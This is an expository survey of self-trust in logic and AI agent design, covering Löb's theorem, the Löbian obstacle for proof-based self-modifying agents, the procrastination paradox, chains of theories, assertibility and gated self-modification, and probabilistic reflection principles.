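# Reflective Oracles and Probabilistic Self-Reference as Alternatives to Proof-Based Self-Trust

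## What it means for a reasoner to trust itself

In logic and decision theory, self-trust is a reasoner's justification for relying on conclusions or choices that it, or an equally strong successor, will reach later. People take it for granted in everyday planning, as when someone decides to sleep on a question and assumes that their judgment in the morning will be worth having. Self-trust is harder to model formally, because a reasoner that describes its own reasoning runs into limits that Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Alan Turing found in the 1930s and Martin Löb found in the 1950s. Since 2013, researchers have taken two approaches to the problem. One requires the reasoner to prove that its successor is reliable, and the other has the reasoner describe itself using probabilities.

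Suppose a program controls the sluice of a reservoir. It can open the sluice tonight or leave the decision to the version of itself that will be running at dawn, when a new river gauge reading has come in. The dawn version will have the same rules of inference, goals and hardware, and it will spend six hours reasoning about a number that nobody knows yet. Tonight's version cannot do that reasoning in advance, but it still has to judge whether waiting is better than acting now.

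"Self-trust" here covers three different things. *Trust in conclusions* means believing what one's own reasoning concludes. If the dawn version concludes that opening the sluice will not flood the village, tonight's version should be able to infer that the village is safe. *Self-prediction* means forming consistent predictions of agents as strong as oneself, including oneself. Suppose a controller of the same make runs the next dam downstream, and each does best to release water when the other holds it back. Each then has to forecast the other, including the other's forecast. *Tiling* means not wanting to replace one's successor with something else. Tonight's version could overwrite the dawn version with a fixed timetable, and the question is whether it would prefer to do so by its own standards.

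An agent can have any of these without the others. A mathematician who believes every theorem she will ever prove still cannot predict which one she will prove next. Ulysses correctly predicted that he would try to go to the Sirens when he heard them, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. An agent may leave its successor alone only because every available replacement looks worse.

### Theories that describe their own proofs

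The exact results start from arithmetic. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences, stated precisely enough that a machine can check any proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Its language can describe only numbers, so Gödel represented every formula and proof by a number, now called its Gödel number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and arithmetic contains a formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the number of a correct proof of the formula with number x. The formula "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)" is the provability predicate. Below, □φ stands for the sentence obtained by substituting φ's number for x in this predicate. On the intended reading, it means that φ is provable in the theory.

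Löb isolated three facts about this predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them for Peano arithmetic, here T for short:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

Roughly, the theory can confirm any proof it has, chain proofs together, and prove that it confirms its own proofs.

The other ingredient is self-reference. An English sentence can refer to itself without a word like "this". If you write the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" twice, the first time in quotation marks, you get a sentence about itself. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, gives the same construction for numbers. Let D be the function that takes the number of a formula with one blank and returns the number of the sentence you get by filling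 the blank with the formula's own number. D is a routine calculation, so arithmetic can express it. Pick any property C that arithmetic can express, let G(x) be the formula "D(x) has property C", and let g be the number of that formula. The sentence G(g) means that D(g) has property C, and D(g) is the number of G(g). So T proves that G(g) holds if and only if the number of G(g) has property C. This result, which holds for every such C, is called the diagonalization lemma. If C is the property of not being the number of a sentence provable in T, then G(g) is Gödel's sentence, which is true and unprovable if T is consistent.

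### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Three years later, Löb answered with a more general theorem: if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The proof uses the diagonalization lemma to obtain a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A). Informally, L means "if this sentence is provable, then A". Suppose T proves □A → A.

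1. T proves L → (□L → A), so by conditions 1 and 2 it proves □L → □(□L → A).
2. Condition 2 breaks up the right-hand side, and T proves □L → (□□L → □A).
3. Condition 3 supplies □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □A.
4. The supposition takes □A to A, so T proves □L → A.
5. But □L → A is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
6. By condition 1, T proves □L, and with step 4 it proves A.

Henkin's question falls out at once. If B is equivalent to □B, then T proves □B → B, and therefore B.

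For example, take Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If Peano arithmetic does not prove the conjecture, then it does not prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" either. This second statement seems weak, and anyone who trusts the axioms will grant it. The theory cannot derive it because the axioms also hold in structures with extra, "nonstandard" numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a structure, one of the extra numbers may satisfy the formula for being a proof of the conjecture although the conjecture is false there, and the axioms do not rule this out. If we replace the conjecture with 0 = 1, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency.

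The proof doesn't depend on □ meaning provability, and Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Löb's theorem* extends the result to every predicate that meets the three conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) reads □ as "the agent believes". An agent meets the conditions if it believes the logical truths, believes what follows from its beliefs by simple inference, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it believes it. If it can also form self-referential beliefs, Löb's theorem holds for it. The standard logic of belief assumes that the agent is sure it does not believe a contradiction. Such an agent believes "if I believe a contradiction, the contradiction is true", because it believes the first half is false. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction. The standard logic of knowledge has a similar problem. One of its axioms is that whatever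 an agent knows is true. The agent knows this about every sentence, so by Löb's theorem it knows every sentence.

How much this proves depends on the self-referential beliefs. The standard logics are consistent and contain no sentence like L. One of Ahrenbach's reasons for adding such sentences is that game theorists already define common knowledge by a self-referential formula (φ holds, and everyone knows this very fact). But that formula is harmless because, unlike L, it never puts the agent's knowledge of the sentence in the "if" part of a conditional. His better reason is that people understand sentences like L, and an agent that knows arithmetic can construct them.

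A reasoner that meets the conditions can accept "if I conclude A, then A" for any A it has already concluded, but it cannot accept the principle for all A and stay consistent. Tonight's version has not yet reached the dawn version's conclusions about the sluice.

### One argument behind the liar and the contrary program

A theory cannot replace its provability predicate with a truth predicate, because by Tarski's theorem no consistent theory in which the diagonalization lemma holds can define its own truth. Suppose T had a formula True(x) such that T proved True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Applying the lemma to ¬True(x) gives the liar sentence λ, for which T proves λ ↔ ¬True(λ). By assumption T also proves True(λ) ↔ λ, so it proves λ ↔ ¬λ and is inconsistent. Gödel's sentence avoids this contradiction only because provability and truth need not coincide.

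Adding a third truth value to true and false does not rescue the definition. Yanofsky points out that if the liar sentence is classed as "meaningless", one can construct a second sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself false or meaningless. If this second sentence is meaningless, then it is also true, which is a contradiction.

Replacing provability with truth also turns Löb's proof into a paradox. From a sentence C equivalent to "if C, then A", one can derive any sentence A without further assumptions. Yanofsky leaves this unresolved as an apparently real paradox and suspects that the lemma needs some restriction. Tarski's theorem already supplies a restriction, because writing "if the sentence with number x is true, then A" in arithmetic requires a truth predicate, which arithmetic doesn't have.

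Prediction fails in a similar way. No program P can always halt and correctly predict, from its code, the output of every program that outputs 0 or 1. For any P that always halts, a theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that there is a program that obtains its own code, runs P on it and outputs the opposite of P's prediction, so P is wrong about that program. If P instead made its prediction by running the program, the program would run P, which would run the program again, and neither would ever finish.

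The same difficulty arises in game theory when the players are programs. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code, each has one definite choice. But if the first plays heads and the second foresees this, the second plays tails, and if the first foresees that, it plays tails too. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. A halting oracle, a black box that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops, would let a player predict ordinary programs. But the opponent can also consult the oracle, and the oracle cannot determine in general whether machines that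 consult it stop.

Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every program that could be producing its data and gives shorter programs more weight, is in the same position. It needs a halting oracle to work out the next bit under each hypothesis without getting stuck on a program that loops, but its hypotheses are programs without such an oracle, so it cannot predict itself. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, consider an oracle that reports a program's output and may answer either 0 or 1 if the program loops. A program can then query the oracle about its own output and return the opposite, which makes the oracle's answer wrong, so unlimited computation does not by itself give self-prediction.

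The liar and the contrary program are the same argument, which Yanofsky restates from a 1969 paper by the mathematician F. William Lawvere. Draw a table with the same items down the side and along the top. In row t and column u write f(t, u), the value that u, taken as a description, assigns to t. Let α be an operation that changes every value into a different one, and define

g(t) = α(f(t, t)).

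The function g takes each entry on the diagonal and changes it using α, so g is not one of the columns. If it were column u, the entry in row u would satisfy f(u, u) = g(u) = α(f(u, u)). Then α would leave f(u, u) unchanged, which contradicts the assumption that α changes every value.

For the liar, the items are formulas with one blank, f(t, u) is the truth value of u with t's number in the blank, and α swaps true and false. A truth predicate would let us write g as a formula, which would make it a column. For the contrary program, the items are programs, f(t, u) is P's prediction of what u outputs when given t's code as input, and α swaps 0 and 1. A program can compute g by calling P as a subroutine, so g is again a column, and P must be wrong in at least one cell. By the contrapositive of the theorem, if the columns do cover every such g, α must leave some value fixed. The diagonalization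 lemma, and with it the sentence L in Löb's proof, follows from this form. Both contradictions depend on α changing every value, as it does when it swaps two definite answers, and the later work on randomized answers starts from that premise.

### Trust without foresight

An agent delegates a decision because its successor will know more or will have thought longer. Researchers therefore require that trust in a successor not depend on predicting its particular actions in advance. They call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit where much of this work began, explained in its announcement *New report* (2015) that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine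 Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) define Vingean reflection as the study of reliable methods for reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner.

The reason is somewhat different when the successor is only as capable as the agent. The agent can follow the successor's reasoning step by step, but it can't finish any sooner. On the same hardware, simulating six hours of thought takes at least about six hours, by which time it is dawn. The agent would also need to know the gauge reading, or run a separate simulation for each possible reading. If a simulation did succeed, the agent would know the decision and could act on it tonight without having to trust the successor.

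So the agent has to reason about how its successor decides. In *Vingean reflection*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played world champion Garry Kasparov. The programmers did not know which moves Deep Blue would make, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games. This gave them good grounds for the more abstract belief that it was trying to win and doing so effectively. This case is easy because the programmers stood outside the program, which did not reason about them or share the principles by which they judged it. Yudkowsky's other example, a chess player with a model of itself deciding whether to think for another minute, is closer to self-trust. The player cannot know in advance what it will think, but it would not continue if it expected its further thinking to be directed at losing.

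Yudkowsky writes that in formal work the principle becomes a rule that the agent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The agent may reason "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe", but it may not rely on "the successor will open the sluice at 5.40". If the successor takes only actions that it has concluded to be safe, the agent wants the general claim that whatever the successor concludes to be safe is safe. For an agent that acts only on proofs and whose successor uses the same theory, this claim is again □A → A.

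MIRI objects that expected utility maximization, the textbook account of rational choice, avoids the difficulty by ignoring the principle. The account allows an agent to be unsure which possible world it is in, but assumes it can deduce exactly what every available act leads to in each world. If the act is "wait for the dawn version", the agent can therefore already deduce what the dawn version would choose in each world.

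An agent may have general grounds for relying on its successor and still choose to change it. Yudkowsky, in *Tiling agents theory*, compares self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves to repeating tiles on a plane. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, model agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. More generally, a property, such as a goal, a rule of inference or a way of making decisions, tiles if an agent that has it does not prefer a successor without it. For example, a taste for risk tiles if an agent that has it does not prefer a cautious successor. The property need not be a good one. A stubborn false belief can tile because an agent that holds it will think any successor without it is mistaken.

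## Agents that act only on proofs (2013–2015)

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied tiling in agents that follow one strict rule. Such an agent has a goal G, which is a sentence like "the village does not flood", and it reasons in a theory T that contains arithmetic. It performs an action b only if it has found a proof in T of the sentence

(the agent does b) → G.

If it finds no such proof, it uses a default its designers chose. The rule works the same way whatever G is. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, an interview with the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar, Creighton (2019) treats this as convenient because researchers can work on the technical problem without first settling what is morally right.

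### Where the approval fails

Suppose the agent A is considering whether to switch on a successor A′ that has the same rule, goal and theory. In the reservoir example, A is tonight's version and A′ is the dawn version. A's own rule requires a proof that switching on A′ leads to G. Under the Vingean principle, it has to argue about all the possible actions at once. Leaving the default aside, and writing □ for provability in T, the argument goes:

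1. A reads the code of A′ and proves that, for every action b, if A′ does b, then □(A′ does b → G).
2. A supposes that A′ does b, and infers □(A′ does b → G).
3. A removes the box and infers that A′ does b → G.
4. A′ does b, by supposition, so G follows. This holds for every b, so G holds whatever A′ does.

The argument breaks at step 3, which needs the following sentence for every b:

□(A′ does b → G) → (A′ does b → G).

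This has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only where T already proves "A′ does b → G" outright. Because of this limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, tonight's version would have to prove in advance that everything the dawn version might do would be safe, including opening the sluice all the way. If it could prove that, the dawn version would have no reason to look for proofs of its own.

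The obstacle also affects agents that never modify themselves. Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) adapts several examples from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In one, a machine M may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can infer that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though the outcome is already known. M can face the same problem without an assistant if it finds a short proof that A is provable but the actual proof of A is astronomically long.

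Expected utility doesn't remove the difficulty if the agent still needs proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two parts, a clever "suggester" that nobody fully trusts and a simple proof checker. After an observation o, the suggester proposes an action a, together with a proof that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

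where EU is expected utility and the fallback is a default policy such as doing nothing. If the proof is valid, the agent performs a. Otherwise it performs the fallback action. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

Before rewriting itself into another agent of this design, the agent needs to know that the action installs the new agent and that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one. Both are facts about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves them. The agent also needs to know that the new agent will never do worse than the new fallback. Its designers would argue for this from the soundness of T (whatever T proves is true), but the agent can't use that argument inside T. If the designers add the missing principle as an axiom, then by Löb's theorem T proves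 that the new fallback is the worst possible policy, with *every* action at least as good.

Fallenstein and Soares find the same problem in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine must compare each proposed rewrite with its default, which is to continue as a Gödel machine. If its theory were inconsistent, it could later accept a rewrite because of a bogus proof, and that rewrite might happen to be the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

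An agent can also fail to rule out a disaster. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes a sequence of agents that each choose in turn to continue, quit or explode. Each agent goes through pairs of an action and a utility, starting with the highest utility, and takes the first action that Peano arithmetic proves will achieve at least the paired utility. Sensible agents would continue indefinitely. But if the next agent considers exploding early in its search, the current agent can approve that agent only by showing that Peano arithmetic does not prove something false about exploding, which would require a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

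### The button nobody presses

If the agent simply trusts its successor without resolving the logical problem, it can fail to achieve its goal. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces the same choice again with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

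The formal version uses the two-part agent, whose fallback is pressing, with an expected utility of 1. Waiting has the same expected utility as whatever the agent does next. Given the trust axiom, the agent proves that its next action will be at least as good as pressing, and therefore that waiting now is at least as good as pressing now.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the informal argument leading to the bad decision requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, not the inconsistency that the trust axiom creates in T. They add that Yudkowsky used a version of this argument in 2013 against one attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and that Fallenstein used another against a system that replaces proofs with probabilities.

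An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has no trust axiom. It cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. The obstacle is useful here, and a repair has to let an agent approve a sound successor while still ensuring that the button gets pressed.

### A chain that runs out

The obvious repair is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the axiom

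□ₙφ → φ

for every formula φ, where □ₙ means provability in Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can then carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T₆. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the box now refers to a different theory. These theories are all consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set too large for ZFC to prove that it exists.

The T₇ agent approves a T₆ agent, which approves a T₅ agent, and so on down to T₀. After these seven rewrites, the T₀ agent cannot justify another in this way. Keeping its code unchanged doesn't help, because running the same code at the next step also counts as having a successor. The button does get pressed, because the first seven agents may put it off, but the T₀ agent has no successor it can trust to press it and so does it itself.

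Starting higher up gains very little. An agent could use a theory above all the Tₙ that includes all these trust axioms, and approve a successor at any finite level, such as a million. But it would have to pick a level, and the countdown would start from there. The countdown also ends after finitely many steps from any other infinite level, because the levels are indexed by ordinals, and every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

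Fallenstein and Soares call this solution unsatisfactory, partly because it limits the number of rewrites. Another reason is that an agent meant to improve itself can prove less after each rewrite. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ does not.

### Chains without a bottom

Herreshoff's "waterfall" goes down forever. Number the theories so that the agent using Tₙ hands over to one using Tₙ₊₁, and let ψ(n) mean that no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. One can build a waterfall by letting Tₙ be Peano arithmetic together with the axiom

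ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

for every φ. Each theory refers to the next, which the diagonalization lemma allows. For any particular n, a computer can check all the numbers up to n. If ZFC is consistent, it will find no contradiction, so Tₙ proves ψ(n) and from it the whole trust principle for Tₙ₊₁. Every agent can therefore approve the next.

These theories are consistent because of the nonstandard numbers from the previous section. In a suitable structure, one of these numbers, k, encodes a contradiction in ZFC. From k onwards ψ is false, so the theories there add nothing to Peano arithmetic. The theory just before k adds only trust in a harmless theory, and each earlier theory adds trust in the next one, back to T₀. All of the axioms hold in this structure, so they don't contradict one another.

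However, they are not all true of the ordinary numbers. Every Tₙ proves that a number like k exists, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent. With the added assumption that no such number exists, Tₙ could prove that the next theory is consistent with that assumption. By an argument like the one for Gödel's second theorem, it could also prove that the next theory is inconsistent with it. So Tₙ refutes the assumption.

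The waterfall agents therefore fail the button test. Each proves that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone presses it, and concludes that it can wait. Their theories imply that the chain of agents ends somewhere, with a last agent that has to press the button. Because the chain actually has no end, every agent waits and the button is never pressed.

Fallenstein found an endless chain of theories that are sound as well as consistent. But each theory Tₙ proves that the next, Tₙ₊₁, is sound only for sentences of the form "for every ℓ, such-and-such holds of ℓ", where a program can check each case. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". If a sentence of this form is false, a program can find a counterexample.

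One can get such a chain from the waterfall by changing what happens if ZFC is inconsistent. Let R₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Rⱼ₊₁ add trust in Rⱼ. Tₙ is now Peano arithmetic plus the following conditional: if k is the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in ZFC, and k is above n, then whatever Rₖ₋ₙ₋₁ proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such k, so the new axioms are true. To show that it can trust Tₙ₊₁ about a sentence φ of the permitted form, Tₙ considers two cases:

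- Suppose ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁, so it also proves φ. If φ were false, ZFC would prove the counterexample too and would be inconsistent. So φ is true.
- Suppose there is a smallest contradiction k. Then Tₙ₊₁ proves nothing that Rₖ₋ₙ₋₁ does not prove, and Tₙ has an axiom for trusting exactly that theory.

The statement "someone presses the button" does not have the permitted form, because no finite wait can refute it. The agents therefore can't use the chain to put off pressing the button. In any case, a sound theory would never prove that someone presses the button if nobody does.

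Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to utilities by giving later rewards less weight. Let γₜ be the weight of time t, with the weights adding up to a finite total, and let u(a, t) and u(f, t) be the expected rewards at time t, each between 0 and 1, if the agent now takes action a or the fallback action f. The claim that a is at least as good as f is equivalent to the following, for all whole numbers M and N:

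(sum of γₜu(a, t) up to M) + (sum of γₜ after M) ≥ (sum of γₜu(f, t) up to N).

The left side is calculated as if a earned the highest possible rewards after time M, and the right side as if f earned no rewards after time N. If a is worse than f, the inequality fails once M and N are large enough. So the claim has the permitted form when all the quantities, including the total weight, are computable fractions.

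Fallenstein's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. It adds to arithmetic a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and for every formula φ the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in this very theory. An agent acts only if it proves that the action will cause no disaster for the next κ steps. When its successor acts one step later, the successor has proved the same about the κ steps after that. The agent may rely on this only for κ − 1 steps, but these and the step it has checked itself add up to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So the agent approves the successor, which approves its own successor in the same way, and the chain never ends.

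The axiom is safe, although it closely resembles the one that Löb's theorem rules out. If κ = 0, the axiom is vacuous, so all the theorems are true. If κ = 1, the axiom asserts only that the theorems are true for κ = 0, which they are, so they are true for κ = 1 as well. By induction, they are true for every value of κ, and an outside observer can conclude that no disaster will ever happen. The agents cannot conclude this themselves. The theory doesn't even prove κ > 0, since it would then prove its own consistency.

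They do press the button if their goal is that someone press it within κ steps. Since κ could be 0, which would leave no time to wait, an agent has to press it now.

However, the agent loses one step each time it relies on another agent's conclusion. This is harmless with a successor, because one time step has also passed. But if an assistant working at the same time proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent can infer safety only for κ − 1. The problem is worse with Weaver's assistant, because its sentence A does not mention κ. The agent can infer only that A holds if κ > 0, and it cannot prove that κ > 0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed only partial success. They had avoided the obstacle by technical means, and they left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it has to work with probabilities.

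Nobody involved expected real systems to act only on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares defend the model by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code and that similar problems are likely to arise for agents that don't rely on proofs. Their later report *Vingean Reflection* (2015), not to be confused with Yudkowsky's piece of the same name, describes proof-based agents as apparently the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

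### Weakening what the agent may infer

Weaver keeps the chain of theories but changes when the machine may act. In a simple version, a machine that has proved "A is provable" could take any action that a proof of A would permit. This resolves the cases of the assistant and the astronomically long proof, but two others remain.

In one of them, M has proved that each of the sentences A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, but it cannot prove "for all n, A(n)". No consistent system that contains arithmetic can always make this step. Let A(n) mean that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in the system. The system can prove that if n does not encode such a proof, a finite check proves A(n), and that if n does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So it proves that every A(n) is provable. If it could then infer "for all n, A(n)", it would have proved its own consistency.

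In the other case, M has proved "A is true or A is provable" but does not know which. Proving either one alone would be enough for M to act, but neither its original rule nor the extended one lets it act on the disjunction. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes a similar difficulty for an agent that ignores any number of boxes in front of a sentence. Such an agent can prove that a copy of itself must have found a proof of safety with some number of boxes, but it can't learn how many by watching the copy.

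Weaver's solution is a new predicate, *assertible*, which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for it. W(A) means that A is assertible. One may infer W(A) from A, and anything that follows from assertible sentences by simple inference is also assertible. If "A or B" is assertible, then at least one of A and B is assertible. If every A(n) is assertible, so is "for all n, A(n)".

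The axioms do not include W(A) → A, which Weaver argues would be circular because it affirms all justifications at once, including any that rely on this same principle. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain W, so the system cannot assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. With either principle, a sentence equivalent to its own non-assertibility would cause trouble. Without them, the system can prove this sentence false but cannot derive a contradiction.

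A further axiom makes all the other axioms assertible. The system can then prove, by going through a proof line by line, that each of its own theorems is assertible. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This resolves both difficult cases. W(A) follows whether A is true or provable. If every A(n) is provable, then every A(n) is assertible, and so is the general statement.

Weaver proves that this is safe for arithmetical sentences. If the arithmetic that M starts from is sound, then for any false arithmetical sentence A, the extended system never proves A, W(A), W(W(A)) or any longer string of this kind. A machine that accepts such strings as permission to act will therefore not act on a false arithmetical claim.

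This gives an agent only limited trust in a successor. Weaver's theorem concerns reasoning in one fixed system, so a successor that adopted new axioms would need a separate argument that those axioms are assertible. Trust is also limited when the successor keeps the same system. Suppose the successor acts on any sentence that has at most five Ws in front of it. Its parent learns that the system proves this sentence and infers that the sentence is assertible, which adds another W. A parent that accepts six Ws can therefore approve a successor that accepts five, and the limit falls with each generation, as it did with T₇. The limit has to fall because, if machines with equal limits could always approve one another, they would all leave the button to the next machine, relying on a false claim that someone presses it, which Weaver's safety result rules out.

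Ahrenbach looks for a solution in the logic of belief itself. The standard logics fail once they contain self-referential sentences, and so do Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief and Jaakko Hintikka's weaker logic of knowledge, which drops the assumption that people always know what they don't know.

One could keep Löb's theorem and drop the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach thinks this would need a serious philosophical defense, since an agent could then know something false. He instead proposes two "Löb-safe" logics with weaker axioms.

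The easiest assumption to give up seems to be that an agent which believes something also believes that it believes it, since people often don't. But the assumption can't be dropped for an agent that acts on proofs in arithmetic, because the corresponding condition for provability is a theorem. Ahrenbach's approach therefore suits models of human belief better than it suits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent.

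*Escaping the Loebian obstacle* denies that the obstacle was a genuine problem, arguing that an agent can map its formal sentences to their meanings. A commenter objects that the original proofs would still hold for an agent with such a mapping. Unless the mapping changes the agent's axioms or its rule for acting, it is hard to see how it would help.

### Machine-checked proofs and gated changes

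In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this work in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, which can generalize over properties and functions as well as objects. They built a tool that derives "if φ is provable, then φ". By Gödel's theorem, higher-order logic alone cannot prove this, so they assumed a large cardinal, an infinite set big enough to contain a model of the logic. Everything provable is true in that model, and for each φ the tool also proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside it, so φ holds if it is provable.

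Assuming a single large cardinal justifies trust in the logic without that assumption, which gives one step of the descending chain. For more steps, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and treat the number still available as a variable, which serves the same purpose as κ. They intended the technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. The computer checks every inference but can't check that the cardinals exist. When Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, had the paper reviewed, MIRI said it had chosen the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover, since the idea of model polymorphism had already been peer-reviewed.

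A recent design divides the work much as Fallenstein and Soares's suggester and checker do. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), an invited paper for the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science, considers programs that can change the rules they run by. A proposer, which can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, submits a change with evidence for it, and a small trusted "gate" checks the evidence. Amin argues that this design is now practical because proof checkers work at scale and language models can write both the changes and the proofs.

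Her main example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level runs the one below it. A program at the bottom can change how the level above carries out its instructions, but only with a proof, checked by the theorem prover Lean, that everything that already worked still works. For instance, the expression (2 3 4) means applying the number 2 to 3 and 4, which normally makes no sense. The system accepts a change that treats this as multiplication and returns 24, because expressions that already worked, such as (+ 1 2), still give the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists for it.

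The gate does not approve changes to itself. Its policy sits one level up, and a program can change that policy only through the gate at that higher level. The small program at the core of Lean that checks the proofs stays fixed throughout. So no agent in the tower has to prove that its own proof system is sound, and Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The tower's guarantee is much narrower than trust in a successor's judgment, since it ensures that old programs keep their old results but not that a change serves anyone's goals. Amin leaves open how far one can take systems that reason repeatedly about their own proofs, and which combinations of program and gate cannot work.

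## A probability distribution that describes itself (2013–2014)

The liar argument and Löb's proof both start from a sentence that has only two possible verdicts, whereas probabilities allow more. Swapping true and false changes every verdict, but replacing each probability x with 1 − x leaves 1/2 unchanged, so a sentence that undermines itself might have probability 1/2. In late 2012 Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate might still contain a function for the probabilities of its own sentences.

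He brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, they spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. The day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that seemed to work. Early in 2013 the four released the result in a draft paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

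### The reflection principle

Take a consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and add one new symbol, P, to its language. For any sentence φ, including sentences that contain P themselves, the expression P(φ) stands for a number, which is supposed to be φ's probability. (Strictly, P applies to φ's Gödel number.) Write Pr(φ) for the probability that φ actually has, as someone outside the language would describe it. Pr is *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

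1. Pr(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth.
2. Pr(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.
3. Pr(φ) = Pr(φ and ψ) + Pr(φ and not ψ), for all φ and ψ.

Pr also has to give probability 1 to the axioms of T.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains these conditions through a random procedure that goes through all the sentences in a fixed order. Whenever the earlier choices leave a sentence open, the procedure adds that sentence with its probability given those choices, and otherwise adds its negation. The result is a complete and consistent theory that contains φ with probability Pr(φ). A coherent distribution is therefore a distribution over complete theories. It assigns probability 1 to everything T proves, however long the proof, and can assign probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that T leaves open.

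So far nothing connects P with Pr. A coherent distribution could be certain of φ and also certain that P(φ) is not 1. The probabilistic reflection principle makes the connection. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The principle has to cover sentences that contain P. An early draft left them out of the main theorem by mistake, and a reader pointed out that the theorem was then trivial, since a distribution that gave every sentence probability 0 or 1 would satisfy it. The proof already covered the harder case, so the authors only had to correct the theorem's statement.

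A converse follows, with weak inequalities in place of strict ones. If Pr assigns positive probability to the sentence a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b. If Pr(φ) were above b, the principle would require Pr to assign probability 1 to P(φ) > b, so the sentence would have probability 0. The same argument rules out values of Pr(φ) below a.

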